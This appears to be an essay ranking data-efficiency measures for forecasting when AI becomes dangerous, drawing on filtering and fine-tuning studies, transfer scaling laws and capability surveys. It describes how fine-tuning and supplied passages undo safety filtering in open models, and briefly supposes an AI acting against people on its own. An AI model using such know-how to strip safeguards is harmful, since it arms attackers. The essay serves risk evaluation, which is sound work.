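Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will be able to cause large-scale harm in some field within two years. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. The table applies the formula to three possible signals, using invented probabilities.

| Signal | Chance of signal if danger is near | Chance if it is not | New forecast if the signal appears | New forecast if it doesn't |
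|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies train on more text | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| A hazardous skill takes much less further training | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| An AI trained on writing from before 1911 derives general relativity | 5% | 0.1% | 93% | 19% |

Larger training sets barely change the forecast because companies would probably use more text anyway. Rediscovering general relativity would change it enormously, but on these figures it would happen only about 1 per cent of the time, and the forecaster would learn almost nothing from its absence. The middle signal is the most useful because the forecaster learns a good deal from either result.

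### Training tokens and human words

The ratio of a model's training tokens to the words a person hears is the best-known measure of data efficiency, and probably the worst for forecasting danger. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Assuming three quarters of a word per token and 150 million words heard by an adult, its ratio was about 1,500. Llama 4 Scout's was about 200,000. Someone who treated a falling ratio as the warning sign would have thought danger was receding from 2020 to 2025, even as models became much more capable.

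The ratio is easy to calculate when a company publishes its token count, although many don't. But it doesn't hold performance fixed, and it counts easily obtained text that the model may not have needed.

Dorner's method for Atari avoids these problems. A company or institute could apply it to language models by training small models each year with the best current methods until they predicted a fixed set of unseen text equally well, and counting the tokens they needed. If all the models trained on the same collection of text, a lower count would reflect better learning rather than better data. A sudden tenfold fall would suggest that someone had found a new way for models to learn. Dorner thinks such trends should interest people who study the malicious use of AI, because a falling need for samples could make new abilities feasible where real-world experience is expensive.

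This measure would have shown rapid progress on Atari before 2020, well before anyone had reason to worry about AI's ability at games. It can also give false alarms, as it would have when researchers merely retuned Rainbow.

### How much further training a hazardous skill takes

A more direct measure is how much extra training a model would need to reach a stated threshold in a hazardous field. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents about biological subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses from some of the training sets. The models trained on the filtered data did much worse than the others on questions meant as a harmless proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

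The researchers then trained the models further on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models still resisted gaining the knowledge after 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens counting two passes through the text. Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within several hundred steps of further training.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, using the same text and questions. If models came to need only a few million tokens of training instead of hundreds of millions, a shortage of specialist text would offer much less protection. Researchers could get a human baseline by estimating how much a biology student has to read to reach the same score.

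A count may be low because the model learns quickly, or because it already knew the material and further training only restores access to it. For the open models of 2023 to 2025, the second cause would mostly have explained a low count. The count would have correctly indicated that their safety training was easy to undo, but not that they learned quickly. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models helps to distinguish the two causes.

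The further training took only about 17 hours on two processors in this experiment, but training a filtered model from scratch takes far more computation. The results matter most for open models, because nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once its weights are available for download. O'Brien and colleagues quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report on this point.

The main weakness is that the test is a proxy. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original four-choice version, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. Even without such guessing, the test measures knowledge of facts, and someone who knows the facts may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

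A prompt can also supply knowledge that a model's training left out. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, and no safeguard in the study withstood further training combined with such a passage. A system can therefore look safer than it is when judged by the number of tokens needed to train knowledge into its weights. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that depends on a search tool may give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the tool directly.

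### How much data earlier training saves

It would be better still to estimate how much specialist data a model will need before building it. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a formula that might make this possible. They trained some models only on Python, a programming language, and others on ordinary text followed by Python. They then worked out how much extra Python the first group would have needed to match the second:

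data saved = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (number of weights)^β

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" measured data in characters. For models pretrained on text and fine-tuned on Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. The table shows what these values imply.

| Weights | Characters of Python used | Characters saved | How much further the Python goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 250 million | 250 times |
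| 1 billion | 1 million | 600 million | 600 times |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 910 million | 92 times |

Earlier training helps most when specialist data is scarce. A model with ten times as many weights saves 2.4 times as much data. Hernandez and colleagues point out that this increase in size has about the same effect as having a hundred times more Python data.

In hazardous fields with little public text, a developer could underestimate how much a model would learn from a few thousand documents, because a larger model could behave as though it had many more. The developer could fit the formula to small models to estimate what the next large one would do.

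The formula might have given some warning of few-shot learning if someone had found it earlier. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated it to a model the size of GPT-3 trained only on ordinary text. They estimated that, given almost no Python, the model would do as well as one trained from scratch on 370 million characters of it, and that 300 characters of examples would raise that figure 2.8-fold. But they published in February 2021, after GPT-3 had shown few-shot learning. They also call the estimate speculative, because they extrapolated far beyond the model sizes they tested and treated examples in a prompt like examples used for fine-tuning.

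These measurements take fairly few resources to collect. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing model on 1 per cent and 10 per cent of the available data to decide whether more is worth buying. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varies the amount of pretraining instead of the model's size, and directly measures how loss changes. This approach would help a forecaster judge whether additional general training would make up for missing specialist text.

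The biggest uncertainty is whether the formula and its three numbers apply outside Python, for example to chemistry. Hernandez and colleagues measured how well models predicted code. They didn't test reinforcement learning or check whether code the models wrote worked. When small models had plenty of Python to train on, earlier training on text made them worse.

### Learning from a manual

A test of reading compares a model's scores with and without an unfamiliar manual. People take the same test after reading the same pages. For hazardous fields, the manual could describe an invented laboratory machine or computer system, so that the test measures a relevant kind of learning without teaching anything dangerous.

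Results on this kind of measure can improve quickly. In the Kalamang experiments, by Google's account, a model caught up with the human learner within about a year. A forecaster following this test would have learned early that a subject's absence from the training data was no longer much of a barrier, at least for some tasks with worked examples.

The best scores on CL-bench have risen by only a few points, so its results would have been less alarming, but they are hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

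Good manuals take work to produce, about 20 hours each for CL-bench. The test must also require more than looking up an answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the right abstract. Those questions suited their study of safeguards but wouldn't show whether a model could learn a procedure. A manual also stops being unfamiliar once it is published, so testers would need a supply of new ones.

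### Actions in an unfamiliar system

Action efficiency has an excellent human baseline, because people and models start the same environment without instructions. But official scores on ARC-AGI-3 didn't approach 100 per cent until September 2026, the same month that OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem and, according to British officials, AI-assisted attacks began to rise. The scores reflected a major change, but they rose too late to help forecast these events.

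A version of ARC Prize's games for computer security would be more useful. ARC Prize says its games test exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning. Someone breaking into an unfamiliar network needs all four abilities. An institute could give AI agents and skilled people the same isolated practice networks and count how many actions each needed to break in. Wasted actions are particularly informative because each one gives defenders another chance to notice an intruder.

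Such a test might cost tens of thousands of dollars per model, as the games do, plus the cost of building networks that no model has practised on. The harness would still be a serious problem, but testers could report the best result from several, since an attacker would also choose the one that worked best.

### Expert hours and rollouts

The amount of teaching a model needs to learn a new profession is a good measure of whether AI has become a fast learner in general. A tester could choose a skill that is new to everyone, such as applying an invented accounting standard, and count the expert hours and rollouts the model needed to reach a set level. People would learn the same skill from the same teachers for comparison. Even a modest study might cost $100,000, because experts would have to teach both the model and the people and mark their work.

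AI companies could partly track data efficiency through their own spending on training data. Patel argued in December 2025 that they wouldn't pay to teach models so many separate skills if a human-like learner were close. If a company suddenly stopped buying expert examples while its models kept learning new professions, that would be strong evidence that the models had become more data-efficient. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this, though, and a company might also stop because it had enough examples or had started using another model as the teacher.

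Forecasts based on this measure would have been right about general learning through mid-2026, when companies were still spending billions on data, but misleading about danger. Models were improving quickly at mathematics and at finding software flaws, where computers can check the work and rollouts take little compute.

### What a model keeps

To test retention, a researcher could teach a model something on Monday, start a new session on Tuesday without the teaching materials, and see what it can still do. People would take the same two sessions. The researcher should report results with and without saved notes, which help more with facts than with skills.

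Current models without notes would score close to zero on anything they had learned only in the first session. Models in 2023 would have scored the same, so this test would not have helped predict their progress in cybersecurity since then. It is more useful for forecasting whether an AI could act against people on its own, because such an AI would have to remember how its opponents had responded.

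Better retention would also make companies' pre-release tests less reliable, because a model that keeps learning after release may acquire a dangerous skill it didn't have during testing. A set of perhaps a few hundred tasks could reveal this change fairly cheaply. The main difficulty is telling whether the model has learned a skill or is just following a good set of notes.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Einstein completed the theory in 1915. The test both limits the AI's data and requires an original idea.

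Nobody knows how much text such a system would need, but the supply from before 1911 is limited. Researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text cleared of later editions, modern footnotes and misdated documents. One explanation of curved space in a 1950s introduction to an older book could ruin the result. The researchers would also know the answer, so they could unintentionally help the model, for instance by choosing which problem it works on.

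An AI would probably pass the test too late for the result to serve as a warning. An AI that could repeat Einstein's work from the same starting point would already be exceptionally good at research, and AI could help criminals or speed up its own development long before that. The test is much better suited to settling arguments about general intelligence than to forecasting danger.

### What companies use to set safety thresholds

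AI companies' published decisions about biological risk concern what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues quote three from 2025. Google DeepMind said that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its critical level for helping novices cause harm. Anthropic took extra precautions with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. None of the quoted statements mentions how much data a model needed or how quickly it could learn more.

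This is a sensible way to set a threshold. An attack does the same harm whether the AI learned from a thousand examples or a trillion, and a threshold based on learning speed would miss models that learn slowly but that companies have already trained at great expense.

Direct measures of capability can also be forecast and checked quickly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how long a task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for forecasters with strong records, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Mythos's result of 3.1 hours came less than three weeks later. Such estimates can exaggerate what models do in real jobs, but they would have reflected recent progress better than the token ratio.

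Learning speed could still help a company decide how long to trust a test result and how large a safety margin to leave. If a model falls just short of a threshold but a little more training would take it past, an open release would be risky even though the model passed its test. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models faces the same risk, although it can inspect their training data.

The table ranks the measures by how much they would help forecast dangerous capability, assuming testers adapt them to a hazardous field where possible.

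| Rank | Measure | Moves early | Concerns the hazard | Human baseline | Resists contamination and harness effects | Strength of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Further training needed to reach a hazardous threshold | Yes | Yes | Possible | Partly | High |
| 2 | Gain from reading a new manual | Yes | If adapted | Yes | Partly | Medium |
| 3 | Data saved by transfer | Yes | If measured there | No | Mostly | Medium |
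| 4 | Actions needed in an unfamiliar system | Sometimes | If adapted | Yes | Poorly | Medium |
| 5 | Expert hours and rollouts per new skill | Sometimes | Partly | Possible | Partly | High for general learning |
| 6 | Tokens needed to reach a fixed score on unseen text | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Medium |
| 7 | Retention across sessions | Unclear | For autonomous AI | Yes | Poorly | Medium |
| 8 | The 1911 test | No | No | One physicist | Poorly | Very high, but rarely seen |
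| 9 | Ratio of training tokens to human words | No | No | Yes | Mostly | Very low |
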